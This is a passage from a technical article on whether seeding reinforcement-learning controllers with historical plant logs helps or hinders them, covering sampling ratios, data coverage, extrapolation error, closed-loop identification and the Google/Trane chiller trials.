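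Half-and-half sampling alone was not enough. On the harder tasks, the critics' values ran away to absurd levels, because the networks extrapolated without limit to actions that the data did not contain. Ball and colleagues prevented this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the outputs of a network layer to a fixed overall length. The critic's final step is Q(s, a) = wᵀ relu(ψ), where ψ is the vector of features that the network has calculated from the state and action, w is a vector of learned weights, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If normalisation holds the length of ψ to at most 1, then

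|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖

The first inequality holds for any two vectors, and the second holds because setting entries to zero can't lengthen a vector. (Standard normalisation of m features gives a length of √m instead of 1, which multiplies the bound by a constant.) The bound applies to every action, including actions no one has tried. On the tank, weights that reproduce values near −40 can't easily produce −4,000 or +4,000 for an unfamiliar heater setting. The estimate may still be wrong, and training can enlarge w, but one bad estimate is less likely to enter the next round of targets and make later estimates grow out of control.

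Layer normalisation matters most when the data are narrow, as a relay's are. In one test, Ball and colleagues kept only 22 human demonstrations out of 500 recorded attempts at tasks for a simulated robot hand. Their method, RLPD, still outperformed earlier methods when it used layer normalisation, but made no progress on any of the tasks without it.

Ball and colleagues also compared half-and-half sampling with plain seeding. When a simulated hand had to spin a pen, the agent found good behaviour sooner with half-and-half sampling because its batches contained rewarded rows more often. On a door-opening task, the agent explored equally well with both methods, but results varied more between runs with plain seeding. The comparison closest to a plant log used large amounts of mediocre data from simulated walking robots. Plain seeding gave the agent an early lead over one without old data, but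 its improvement then slowed and it finished behind. Ball and colleagues think the likely reason is that the agent drew too few of its own recent rows. This is consistent with the proportions involved, since an agent seeded with a million rows, a common size for such datasets, would still draw 80% old data after 250,000 steps. Half-and-half sampling kept the early gain and matched the final performance of the agent without old data.

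RLPD was tested on 30 tasks, with 10 runs per setting, but all of them used simulated robots and none involved a slow thermal process. The method also does little to improve the first days of operation. Competing methods that trained offline beforehand often started better, and RLPD caught up after roughly 10,000 online steps. Some simulators can run that many steps in minutes, but a plant with five-minute steps would need about 35 days.

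Half-and-half sampling can weaken or strengthen the old controller's influence, depending on how much old data there is. With a year's log, the old data's share of the training samples after a month is 50%, down from 92% with plain seeding. With a seed of only 1,440 rows, the share after 45 days is 50% instead of 10%, and it stays at 50% however much data the agent adds. By then, each old row would be sampled nine times as often as each of the agent's own. If the small seed came from a poor controller, plain seeding would be the better choice because the old data's share shrinks as the agent adds its own.

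### How large should the share be?

The share of old data matters because a critic can rarely fit all its data at once. It minimises the average squared gap between its estimates and their targets, and the sampling method determines how much each row counts in that average. Suppose the tank's log implies a value of −45 for heating at some temperature, while the agent's own rows imply −35 because technicians have since fitted the 3 kW heater. If nothing in the state distinguishes the two periods, the best single estimate is the weighted average of the two values. That is about −44 if rows are sampled uniformly from the year's log and a month of the agent's own data, −40 if half the samples are old, and −36 if a tenth are. If the plant has not changed and the network can represent all the data accurately, the share mainly affects how fast the agent learns.

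Ball and colleagues found RLPD fairly insensitive to the exact share of old data used in training. Using one quarter old data slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but it made learning slower and less reliable where rewards were rare. They recommend one half as a compromise.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROAD*, found larger differences. They tested six fixed shares on 24 simulated robot tasks, with agents that had already trained offline on the same data:

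| Fixed share of old data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.07 |
| 10% | 62.15 |
| 20% | 57.28 |
| 30% | 58.66 |
| 40% | 56.49 |
| 50% | 56.26 |

A 10% share of old data gave the best average score, but each of the six shares was best on at least one task. On expert data from a simulated running robot, 50% was best. On mediocre data from a two-legged walker, the score was 59 with 10% and 32 with 50%. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only four times, and some results vary implausibly, such as the scores on one maze task of 70 at 10%, 8 at 20% and 39 at 30%. The differences between the averages for shares above 10% are probably noise. The drop in the average at 0% looks more reliable, because on some tasks the agent failed almost completely without old data.

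Their own method, ROAD, adjusts the share during training. It repeatedly chooses among five shares, from 10% to 50%, favouring those that have recently scored well. The score rises when the critic assigns higher values to the agent's actions than to the logged ones in the logged states. It falls when the critic does the same in the agent's own recent states, because early in training that tends to be a sign of overestimation. ROAD averaged 71.95, compared with 58.45 for picking one of the five shares at random.

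The first half of that score is its weak point on a plant log, because it depends on the log having enough rows for the critic to compare actions reliably in the logged states. Yang and colleagues warn that the score may become unreliable when the data are very sparse or narrow. A relay's log contains only one action for each state, so the critic has little to compare.

Song, Lee and Park (2025), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, weight each stretch of experience by how closely it matches what the agent's current policy would do. Old data therefore count for a lot while the agent still behaves like the old controller, and for less as its behaviour changes. In simulated tasks, this reduced the early losses of several algorithms and improved their final performance. Yang and colleagues object to rules of this kind because they discard much of what old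 data can teach about the environment. For example, an agent can learn from last winter's log how the plant responds to frost, even if it would now choose different setpoints.

### A simulated office where seeding raised the bill

These experiments all concern robots. For heating, *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of seeding. It used the simulator that Goldfeder and colleagues published with their building records, set up to represent a two-storey office in Mountain View, California. Every five minutes, a soft actor-critic agent chose setpoints for the hot water supply temperature (37 to 82 °C) and the supply air temperature (12 to 27 °C). The reward weighted comfort at 0.2 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.4 each.

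The legacy controller was a fixed schedule that kept the water at 77 °C from 06:00 to 19:00 and at 42 °C otherwise. Li and Zhang trained one agent from a buffer seeded with 1,440 of the controller's transitions and another from an empty buffer. They also ran the building with both setpoints at their minimum all day to find the lowest possible cost.

| Control | Buffer at the start | Cost per day | CO₂ per day |
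|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | – | $41.27 | 22.82 kg |
| SAC | 1,440 schedule transitions | $37.18 | 20.42 kg |
| SAC, seven variants | 1,440 schedule transitions | $37.35–37.42 | 20.47–20.80 kg |
| SAC | empty | $35.57 | 19.76 kg |
| Both setpoints at minimum | – | $35.51 | 19.55 kg |

No row in the table involved occupant discomfort. The seeded agent improved on the schedule by 9.9% but still cost $1.67 a day more than the minimum. The agent that started with an empty buffer came within $0.06 a day of the minimum. Li and Zhang therefore attribute $1.61 of the seeded agent's $1.67 gap, or 96%, to the seeded data.

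The best policy was to turn both settings down to the minimum and leave them there, because the building needed hardly any heating to stay comfortable. The simulated day was 6 July 2023, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C. Electricity accounted for all but seven cents of the $35.51 cost, mostly for fans and pumps that the agent could not switch off.

Li and Zhang name three conditions that appear necessary for seeding to do this much harm: the old controller is far from optimal (here it cost 16% more than the minimum), the best action lies at the edge of the permitted range, and comfort or safety limits don't force the agent away from that edge. They expect the best setpoints in a cold winter to lie inside the range and closer to the schedule's, so seeding should do less damage then.

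The condition about the edge follows partly from how soft actor-critic works. Its actor draws a number from a bell curve and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. To choose −1 every time, it would have to concentrate nearly all its probability near −1. The entropy bonus discourages this because the distribution's entropy falls without limit as the probability concentrates. This affects any soft actor-critic agent, seeded or not, and Li and Zhang consider it a plausible reason for the remaining six cents.

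### Did the seeded data cause the difference?

Li and Zhang do not report how many times they repeated each training run with different random numbers. Without repeats, a single lucky or unlucky run could produce a misleading gap. The seven variants partly make up for this, because they all cost within 24 cents of the standard seeded agent despite changes to the reward weights, the planning horizon and the agent's inputs. A second agent with an empty buffer, which had a wider range of water temperatures, cost $35.51. A gap of $1.61 between two such tight groups is unlikely to be chance. One more seeded run, with a longer horizon and double weight on comfort, cost $38.49, which is outside the 0.7% band in which Li and Zhang place all seeded runs. However, it had a different goal and used more heat to pursue it.

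It is less clear how the seeded rows caused harm. Li and Zhang argue that costly transitions at 77 °C biased the critic towards high temperatures. But the rows record those high costs, so an off-policy critic should learn from them that hot water is expensive. A more likely explanation is that the old schedule always ran hot by day and cool by night. Because the agent's inputs include the time of day, the critic could attribute the high daytime costs to the hour instead of the water temperature. The agent could separate the two effects only by trying other combinations itself, such as cool water at noon.

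Those experiments should soon outnumber the 1,440 old rows, and the bias should fade. Whether that happened depends on two details that Li and Zhang do not give. One is how many steps the agent collected in each of its 615 training rounds. *Scripts* gives a default of 50, while Google's *Scripts*, the reference page for the official code, gives a default of one. With 50 steps, the old data would make up 13% of the rows drawn for training after 200 rounds, when the seeded agent had roughly converged, and under 5% at the end. With one step, the figures would be 88% and 70%.

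Li and Zhang restarted training every 15 rounds to save memory, but they also do not say whether each restart reloaded the original seeded rows. Both documentation pages list a path to a starter buffer as a required setting whenever the training program launches. The program also saves the current buffer at intervals, so a restart could have loaded either version. If it loaded the original and discarded the agent's own rows, the old data's share of the buffer would never have fallen below 66%, even at 50 steps a round. The experiment would then show the effect of repeatedly reloading the old data, and an engineer could avoid the problem by letting that data's share shrink as the agent adds its own rows.

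If the old data's share of the batches did fall below 5%, something other than the batches must have preserved the bias. The network itself may have done so, because early training can leave a network less able to learn new things. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in simulated robot tasks. Offline training had produced a poor policy in 23 cases, and in 13 of them, resetting the network's weights while keeping the old data gave better results.

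Seeding the buffer with an equal number of random transitions would show whether the gap comes from the schedule's data or from having any pre-filled buffer. Running the agent on a winter day would test the three conditions, since the only scenario so far meets all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also calibrated the simulator on just three July days, with an average temperature error of about 0.6 °C over the validation day. They had not tried a trained agent on a real building.

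The largest gap concerning early behaviour is that Li and Zhang report only the cost after training. The seeded agent may well have had a lower cost during its first simulated weeks, when a warm start is supposed to help.

In Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues' study of the same building, the seeded agents scored −119.2 and −115.2 over a July fortnight, against −167.5 for the schedule, and also beat it in four later fortnights from August to November. So the seeded data did not limit the agents to the schedule's performance. The researchers then averaged one agent's setpoints over whole weeks, and even these constant settings did better than the schedule. That supports Li and Zhang's view that the schedule was a poor controller to learn from. The study did not include an agent that started with an empty buffer, so it is unclear whether the seeded agents would have done better without the old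 data.

### A tractor and a boiler

The hybrid tractor study, *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control*, is the main engineering case in favour of seeding. Its agent learned in simulation how to divide the required power between engine and battery. The measure was the number of training episodes before the reward settled:

| Seeded data | Episodes to converge | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,000 | 1.75 gal |
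| Optimal schedule | 25,000 | 1.75 gal |
| Optimal schedule and 110 kW rule, mixed | 32,000 | 1.76 gal |
| 110 kW rule only | 40,000 | not reported |

The optimal schedule came from dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions when the whole duty cycle is known in advance. Seeding the agent with this schedule cut training time by about a third, but no plant's historian contains such data. The 110 kW rule is the closest equivalent here to a legacy controller, and the agent seeded only with that rule took longer to train than the agent with no seed.

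Even the favourable figures probably overstate the benefit. The unseeded agent began with entirely random actions, while the seeded ones began with half their actions random, and an agent that explores less at the start may settle sooner with or without old data. The optimal schedule filled about a quarter of the buffer and the mixture about half, so the seeded runs differed in the amount of data as well as its quality. The study gives one figure per setting and no spread between repeated runs, so the difference between 37,000 and 40,000 could be chance. Final fuel use was practically the same in every case reported, so seeding changed how long the agent took to learn but not the quality of its policy.

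In the boiler study, Pu and colleagues trained their agent offline instead of seeding a buffer. They calculated that the best version, with rewards summed over three steps, would use 5.8% less energy than manual operation. It tended to run the coal feeder and the air blower more slowly than the operators had.

The 5.8% is difficult to interpret because Pu and colleagues examined the agent's actions on recorded states, which resulted from the operators' actions. If the agent feeds less coal at 10:00, the steam flow recorded at 10:05 still comes from the coal the operators fed. On a live boiler, the steam might have dropped and the agent might have had to make up the difference. The study also has no agent that started without the historical data, so it can't show how much exploration the pre-training would save. It does show that a policy trained on an ordinary plant's log can make mostly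 reasonable decisions in familiar conditions. About one decision in six was still wrong, but the policy is a better starting point than random actions.

### What decides whether seeding helps

The old controller's data helps more when the reward is hard to find without it. The ticket-booking agent of Lipton and colleagues, which made no progress without its seed data, is the extreme case, and Yang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Their simulated robot arm, which had to bring a kitchen into a specified arrangement, scored 0.4 without old data and 44 with a tenth. A running robot, which receives a reward at every step, improved only from 70 to 74. Most plant controllers also get frequent feedback. They receive an energy reading and a temperature error every five minutes, so an agent can learn something from almost any action, and a mediocre log adds less.

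How much the log helps depends on how good its data are compared with what the agent could soon achieve by itself. In the tractor study, optimal data sped up learning and rule-based data did not. In the simulated office, the agent quickly found something better than the schedule, after which the old data mostly hindered it. Li, Ni and colleagues proposed a related rule for agents already trained offline. If the log's average reward is higher than that of the policy trained on it, the agent should keep drawing on the log during live learning. If the policy's average reward is higher, methods that protect the policy work better, including WSRL, which discards the log. The rule was right in 45 of 63 simulated settings and clearly wrong in three.

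That rule is awkward to apply to a plant because an engineer can calculate the log's average reward in a few minutes but has to run the new policy to measure its reward. When Li, Ni and colleagues used the critic's estimates instead of measured rewards, the rule was right in only 51% of cases and gave the opposite of the correct answer in 30%.

Whether seeding saves money can also depend on the period over which the owner counts the cost. If the seeded agent's extra $1.61 a day in Li and Zhang's simulation persisted, it would total about $540 over the last eleven months of the first year. Seeding would then save money that year only if an unseeded agent cost at least $18 a day more than a seeded one during the first month. That is over 40% of the schedule's daily bill, which seems a lot for a mild summer in an office where the fans and pumps run regardless. On a boiler that must hold its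 steam pressure, a month of near-random firing could easily cost more than that, though the owner might not allow it.

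## Why can the logs not show what untried actions would do?

Changing the old data's share of the training batches does not change what the data contain. The tank's log has thousands of minutes with the heater on and thousands with it off, all between about 58 and 62 °C, but none with the heater on at 65 °C. A better policy might well keep the heater on at 65 °C, for instance to store heat while electricity is cheap. The Q-function will return a value for that action, but the value will be a guess.

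Gaps can also lie in the middle of the plant's normal range, where they are harder to notice. If a controller always gives the same command for the same reading, its log cannot be used to separate the command's effect from the reading's, however long the controller has run.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that a new policy would visit. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express it as a ratio. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's rows that have state s and action a, and let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the new policy would spend taking action a in state s. (Their definition discounts later steps, as the Q-function does.) The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number that satisfies

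d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

for every state and action. A policy that spends 2% of its time on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the log has a C of at least 20. A policy that behaves exactly like the old controller has a C of 1. The coefficient affects how much data an agent needs. In the bound given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of samples that suffices to get within a set distance of the best policy grows in proportion to that policy's C.

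A deterministic controller takes only one action in each state, so μ(s, a) is zero for all other actions. If a new policy acts differently in even one state that it reaches, the ratio there is a positive number divided by zero, and C is infinite. Recording for longer doesn't help, because ten years of logs from the same controller would still contain no rows with the new policy's action in that state. Until its first departure, the new policy acts as the old controller would, so the departure happens in a state the old controller also reaches. The log may contain that state thousands of times, but always with the old controller's action.

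According to the same survey, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy when the best policy's C is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that consistent improvement is impossible *without further assumptions*. That qualification matters on a plant, because the basic theory assumes that data on one combination of state and action reveal nothing about similar ones, whereas an engineer would assume that a heater warms water at 62.5 °C about as fast as at 61 °C. The log can't show how far such an assumption holds. If the tank has a thermal cut-out that trips at 64 °C, water at 65 °C will cool even when the agent orders heating, and no row below 62 °C would show this.

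Coverage also depends on how the engineer defines the state. Suppose a new policy keeps the tank between 59.5 and 60.5 °C. If the state includes the relay's position, C is infinite, because the relay never switched off at 60.5 °C on the way up. The engineer can leave the position out if the reward depends only on the temperature and the command, because the position does not affect how fast the water warms in the next minute. If the reward also penalized each switch, the position would have to stay in. Without the position, the log contains both heating and cooling at every temperature in the band. The new policy would heat for the same fraction of the time in a range a quarter as wide, so it would visit each combination of temperature and command about four times as often as the relay did, and C would be about 4. Redefining the state does not help at 65 °C, because that temperature is outside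 the relay's band.

Actions that appear only rarely in the log can also mislead. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a choice between several actions, where one always gives a reward of 0.5 and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these others appears in the log only once and happened to give 1, its average is the highest in the data. They prove that choosing the action with the highest average can lose nearly 0.3 in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the best action makes up over 90% of the records. On a plant, an operator's one-off intervention could similarly look very effective because it coincided with a fall in demand.

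### How guesses turn into overestimates

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic Q-values of unseen state-action pairs. They name several causes. If the log lacks an action, the network must estimate its value from similar rows. If an action has random effects, a few rows may misrepresent them. State-action pairs that the old controller rarely used carry little weight in training.

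The effect of missing actions is easiest to see when the agent uses a table instead of a neural network. Suppose the tank agent's table has one cell for each combination of rounded temperature, heater position and command, and every cell starts at zero. As Q-learning goes through the log, it calculates each target using the higher of the values for "on" and "off" in the next state. The relay only gave one of those commands in that state, so the cell for the other still holds zero. Because the tank's rewards are all negative, zero is the higher value. The target therefore equals r, and the cell for heating at 60.50 °C settles at −1.12.

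In the finished table, the commands the relay gave have negative values, and those it never gave still have their initial value of zero. An agent that picks the highest value would therefore do the opposite of the relay. It would keep heating at 62.06 °C, leave the heater off at 58 °C, and switch it every minute in between. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that Q-learning from a fixed dataset converges to the best policy for an altered plant, in which each missing action ends the episode with a reward equal to its cell's initial value.

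A neural network gives untried actions values derived from the logged rows, rather than leaving them at zero. No one has checked how it derives them, and some of these guesses will be too high and others too low. The errors don't cancel out, because taking the maximum favours the high guesses. Suppose both commands are really worth −40. The network values the logged command correctly, and its guess for the untried one is equally likely to be −35 or −45. The maximum is then −35 half the time and −40 otherwise, or −37.5 on average. With ten untried actions that have independent errors of this size, the maximum would almost always be −35. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality and notes that the errors may vary far more where data are scarce.

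The overestimate then spreads through bootstrapping, which means computing one estimate from another. If the value at 62 °C is 5 points too high, the target for the row a minute earlier is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 points too high, and the estimate half an hour earlier is about 3.7 points too high. Logged actions therefore get wrong values too. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on this error: the error of an estimate is at most the new error from the latest update plus γ times the largest expected error in the next state. If every update adds half a point, the total can reach 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points, which is more than the values in the tank example.

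An agent that learns on a live plant would eventually try an action it had overrated, get a lower reward than it expected and reduce its estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that this correction never happens with a fixed log.

Experiments with simulated robots show how severe the problem can be. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard off-policy agent on a million transitions from an expert policy for a hopping robot. The agent soon chose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. In another test, two agents trained on the same data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. Yet the data varied far more than a relay's log would, because the agent controlling the robot was still learning and added random noise to its actions.

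Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert data from a simulated running robot. The agent's Q-values grew to large positive numbers while its actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not solve this. Fujimoto and colleagues and, more recently, *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) explain that giving some rows more weight can't show what untried actions would do either, because a weight can only multiply a row that exists.

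### A log that fits three different plants

The difficulty does not come only from neural networks or from maximisation. It already appears in a plant with one state variable and a simple rule:

x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u

Here x could be a temperature's deviation from its setpoint and u the change in heating power from its usual level. When u = 0, the deviation shrinks by a tenth per step. The legacy controller always sets u = −0.4x, so x′ = 0.9x − 0.2x = 0.7x. If x starts at 10, the log shows x as 10, 7, 4.9, 3.43 and so on, and the first three commands as −4, −2.8 and −1.96.

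Suppose an engineer fits a model of the form x′ = ax + bu to this log. Substituting the controller's rule gives x′ = (a − 0.4b)x, so every pair of values for a and b with a − 0.4b = 0.7 fits perfectly. The table shows what three such models predict from x = 10.

| Model | a | b | Next x if u = −4, as logged | Next x if u = 0 | Next x if u = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True plant | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
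| Heating has no effect | 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Heating cools | 0.5 | −0.5 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

No test on the logged data can distinguish these models, since their predictions differ only for commands the controller never gave. An agent that relied on the "heating cools" model would choose u = x to bring the deviation to zero in one step. On the true plant this gives x′ = 1.4x, and a deviation of one degree would exceed ten degrees after seven steps.

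Random disturbances don't resolve the ambiguity. A cold draught changes x, but the controller then changes u in exact proportion, so the two columns still move together. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, show this for the same kind of plant with noise, and add that knowing the controller's rule does not help. The rule is just the relation between x and u that the log already contains.

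Fitting software will still return an answer, often by choosing the tied coefficients with the lowest a² + b². For this log that gives a = 0.60 and b = −0.24, so the software would report that heating cools the plant. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a set of guidelines for process data, warns that models fitted to records from plants under feedback control can have coefficients with the wrong sign, and gives a distillation column as an example. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows that a parameter engineers can determine with the controller disconnected may be impossible to determine when the controller is running.

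### What control theory requires of the data

Control engineers have studied this problem for half a century as closed-loop identification, which means fitting a model of a plant to data recorded while a controller is running it. They often have no alternative because, as Gustavsson and colleagues note, the controller may have to stay in place for safety or production reasons.

The main requirement for identifying a plant's behaviour from data is persistent excitation, which means the inputs must vary enough to reveal that behaviour. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of its last n values is always zero, excluding the sum whose weights are all zero. A constant signal has order 1, since its current value minus its previous value is always zero, and a sine wave has order 2. Models with more coefficients generally need inputs of higher order.

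Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković work out in *Informative data* exactly how much excitation a linear plant under a linear controller needs. For a common class of models, random disturbances alone are enough if the controller uses either readings or its own commands from at least as many steps back as the model does. The model x′ = ax + bu goes back one step in both, while the rule u = −0.4x uses only the current reading. The rule is one step short, so the setpoint has to supply excitation of order 1.

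In this idealised case, a constant nonzero setpoint would be enough to identify b, provided there are disturbances. A real plant usually has an unknown offset as well, so the setpoint has to change at least once. Suppose an operator raises it by 5, and the controller computes u = −0.4(x − 5). At x = 10 the command is now −2 instead of −4, and the next x is 8 instead of 7. Two more units of heating raised the next x by 1, so b = 0.5. The models in which heating has no effect or cools the plant can't produce that row.

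A change of tuning also lets the log separate a from b. If the controller uses u = −0.4x for one month and u = −0.2x for the next, x shrinks by a factor of 0.7 and then 0.8. The equations a − 0.4b = 0.7 and a − 0.2b = 0.8 have only one solution, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Gustavsson and colleagues show that switching between two suitably different controllers is enough for linear plants with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. An old log may already contain such a switch if someone retuned the loop and the plant stayed the same.

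A controller with an integral term can pass the test even without outside help. On the one-step plant, its command depends on past errors, so the same reading occurs with different commands. But if the state includes the accumulated error, the controller still takes only one action in each state, so C is infinite for any policy that acts differently.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If a plant is known to be linear, two different commands at one temperature are enough to determine the effect of heating at every temperature. Concentrability doesn't assume linearity, so the data must include every combination that the new policy would visit. A neural network trained on a plant log has neither guarantee. It can represent curves and thresholds that a linear model can't, but a few test commands don't determine what it will predict elsewhere.

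### The chiller trials by Google, DeepMind and Trane

The best-documented case on working plants is Luo and colleagues' test of an agent called BCOOLER at two sites. One chiller plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site the legacy controller was a fixed set of rules from Trane, which supplied the building management system. The agent chose values for 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow, and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers.

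The historical data covered less than a year, and many of the actions never changed because the rules were deterministic. Neural networks trained on these data often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone. This is the "heating has no effect" model for a whole building. The networks' prediction errors were low because a setting that never changes does not help predict the logged results. But an agent that compares possible actions needs to know how each one affects energy use, which those networks had not learned.

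Because ordinary accuracy scores could not reveal the fault, the team built tests of the model's sensitivity to actions:

1. Cooling experts and engineers worked out how energy use or another prediction should respond to a change in one action. They checked this against historical data from similar conditions. At a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), for example, two chillers used more power than one, while at 800 tons they used less.
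2. The team took a recorded situation, changed only that action in the model's input, and noted how the prediction changed. One test moved a chiller's temperature setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit up and down from 42 °F.
3. They compared the predicted change with the expected one and averaged the scaled errors over all tests.

The method's strength is that it relies on knowledge from outside the log, but it can only check relationships that someone already understands. The team eventually had a few dozen of these. The average became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

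To make the models use the actions, the team reduced the number of inputs. They started with the actions that directly affected each prediction and added a few important measurements that were unlikely to be confounders (variables that influence both the action and the result). They also gave groups of predictions separate sections of the network with their own inputs, since water flow depends on far fewer settings than energy use does. These changes sometimes increased prediction error, which the team accepted to get more realistic responses to actions.

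The model still failed to learn some relationships, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affected total energy use, although these pumps consume a lot of power. One solution was to train only on data from BCOOLER's own operation and discard the old controller's data, which were about ten times as plentiful. Luo and colleagues suspect that settings in the old data moved together too closely for the model to separate their effects. BCOOLER's data were more varied partly because it explored 5% of the time, choosing randomly among permitted actions but favoring those that looked promising or uncertain.

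This choice took time because new data came in slowly, but the facility managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks.

### Predicting without bootstrapping

Luo and colleagues also avoided the Q-learning target by training the networks to predict the average power the plant actually used over the following 15 minutes. A target that sums or averages recorded results is called a Monte Carlo target. It contains no maximum over untried actions and no estimate from the next state, so a wrong guess can't spread from row to row. Their reasons included the known problems of off-policy training on fixed data and facility managers finding a fixed horizon easier to understand than discounting.

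Summing logged rewards biases the agent towards the policy that produced them. The agent improved on that policy in small steps by retraining every day on data that included its latest decisions. The short horizon also ruled out decisions with lasting effects, such as how many chillers to run.

Even with Monte Carlo targets, the agent could still choose an overrated action. Every five minutes it scored up to 100,000 possible actions, and the highest score was likely to be an overestimate. As a precaution, the team trained ten networks and lowered the scores of actions on which the networks disagreed, a form of pessimism.

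The agent also had to meet 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints by never proposing a forbidden setting. It could only predict the measurements, so it discarded any action that the networks predicted would break a limit, with a safety margin that grew the more their predictions differed. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the old controller took over again. In other cases they ruled out settings that the old controller used, and the team relaxed them. In one of the trials, the agent kept within the measurement limits about as well as the old controller did.

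Some faults in the data became apparent only during operation, when engineers noticed odd behaviour or the building system returned control to the old rules.

Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and the old controller alternating daily. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and cooling load, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Trane's rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them beforehand. In the one trial the team plotted over time, the savings grew, which could reflect better data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

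Condenser water carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The old rules kept its setpoint at a fixed value, so their log couldn't show how other values would affect power use. BCOOLER made some of its savings by choosing lower values on average. The towers then used more power, but the chillers saved more than that.

The trials therefore support collecting new data, but they don't show how much each measure contributed. They were too short to compare versions of the agent with and without the old data. A better model might have extracted more from the old log, or the agent might have saved energy even with the old log kept.

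### Adding variety, and what it costs

An engineer who finds too little variety in a log can look for more in the plant's history. Periods of manual operation are the easiest source, since operators rarely respond to the same reading in the same way. Using these records adds no new risk to the plant, but it can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, an operator may raise the coal feed because a colleague phoned to say steam demand is about to increase. If the log doesn't record the call, the extra coal will appear to cause the drop in steam pressure that the higher demand produces. Manual periods may also cluster around start-ups and faults, when the plant behaves unusually.

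Deliberate changes of setpoint leave the existing controller and its protections in charge. Raising the tank's thresholds from 58 and 62 °C to 61 and 65 °C for a week would add data on both heating and cooling at temperatures up to 65 °C. Users would get hotter water and the tank would lose more heat, so someone must first confirm that this is acceptable. If operators raise a setpoint only on cold days, its effect will be hard to separate from that of the weather. Choosing the days at random avoids this problem.

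Adding a small test signal to the controller's commands gives more information per hour. In the one-variable plant, suppose each step lasts five minutes, random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, and the engineer adds +1 or −1 to each command at random. The table shows how the size of the signal affects the time needed to estimate b = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1.

| Test signal | Rows needed | Time | Increase in the spread of x |
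|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 100 | about 8 hours | 12% |
| ±0.2 | 2,500 | about 9 days | 0.5% |

A signal one fifth the size takes 25 times as long. Cautious testing on a slow plant is therefore possible but takes a long time, and the plant has to stay unchanged throughout. If the plant is nonlinear, the signal must also move the process through the range of interest, so a tiny signal may never reveal a threshold. *A novel corrective-source term approach to modeling unknown physics* (2022) reports this problem in simulated aluminium production. Data from the well-controlled process varied too little for modelling, so the study added random changes to the control inputs to move the process out of its standard conditions.

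Keeping the controller on during a test doesn't necessarily make the data worse. For a first-order process with a limit on how much the output may vary, Gustavsson and colleagues calculated that the most informative experiment combines tight feedback with an added random signal. Their rule of thumb is to reduce the output's variation as far as possible with a good controller, then add a test signal large enough to bring the variation up to the permitted level. A newer method, in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025), also adds a probing signal to a running loop while keeping the output disturbance within set limits.

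Test data can lose their value when a new controller takes over. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where changing the controller altered the data so much that earlier experiments were no longer relevant for modelling. The physics in an old transition may still be correct, but the plant now mostly operates under other conditions. Tests are therefore most useful in the range where the new policy is likely to operate.

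Safety limits which inputs an engineer can test. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) applied a small test signal of ±0.2 to the purge gas setpoint in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant whose reactor gives off a great deal of heat. The study avoided temperature tests because they risk thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction produces more heat. Data from such a test show how the plant responds to small changes in the purge, but not how the reactor responds to a large change in temperature.

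## Can cautious training on the logs make up for narrow data?

Test signals and setpoint changes take time and need the plant owner's agreement. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do without them by training a complete policy on the existing log. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, its main algorithms keep the agent from acting on bad guesses about untried actions. Some keep the policy close to the logged actions. Others lower the estimated values of actions not in the log, avoid evaluating those actions, or train the agent on a model of the plant and restrict where it may rely on that model.

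Cautious training can stop extrapolation error from ruining a policy, but it adds no information about what an untried action would do. If the log holds only one action for each state, these algorithms largely reproduce the legacy controller when they work as intended. Any improvement then has to come from knowledge the engineer adds or from a lucky guess.

### Staying close to the logged actions

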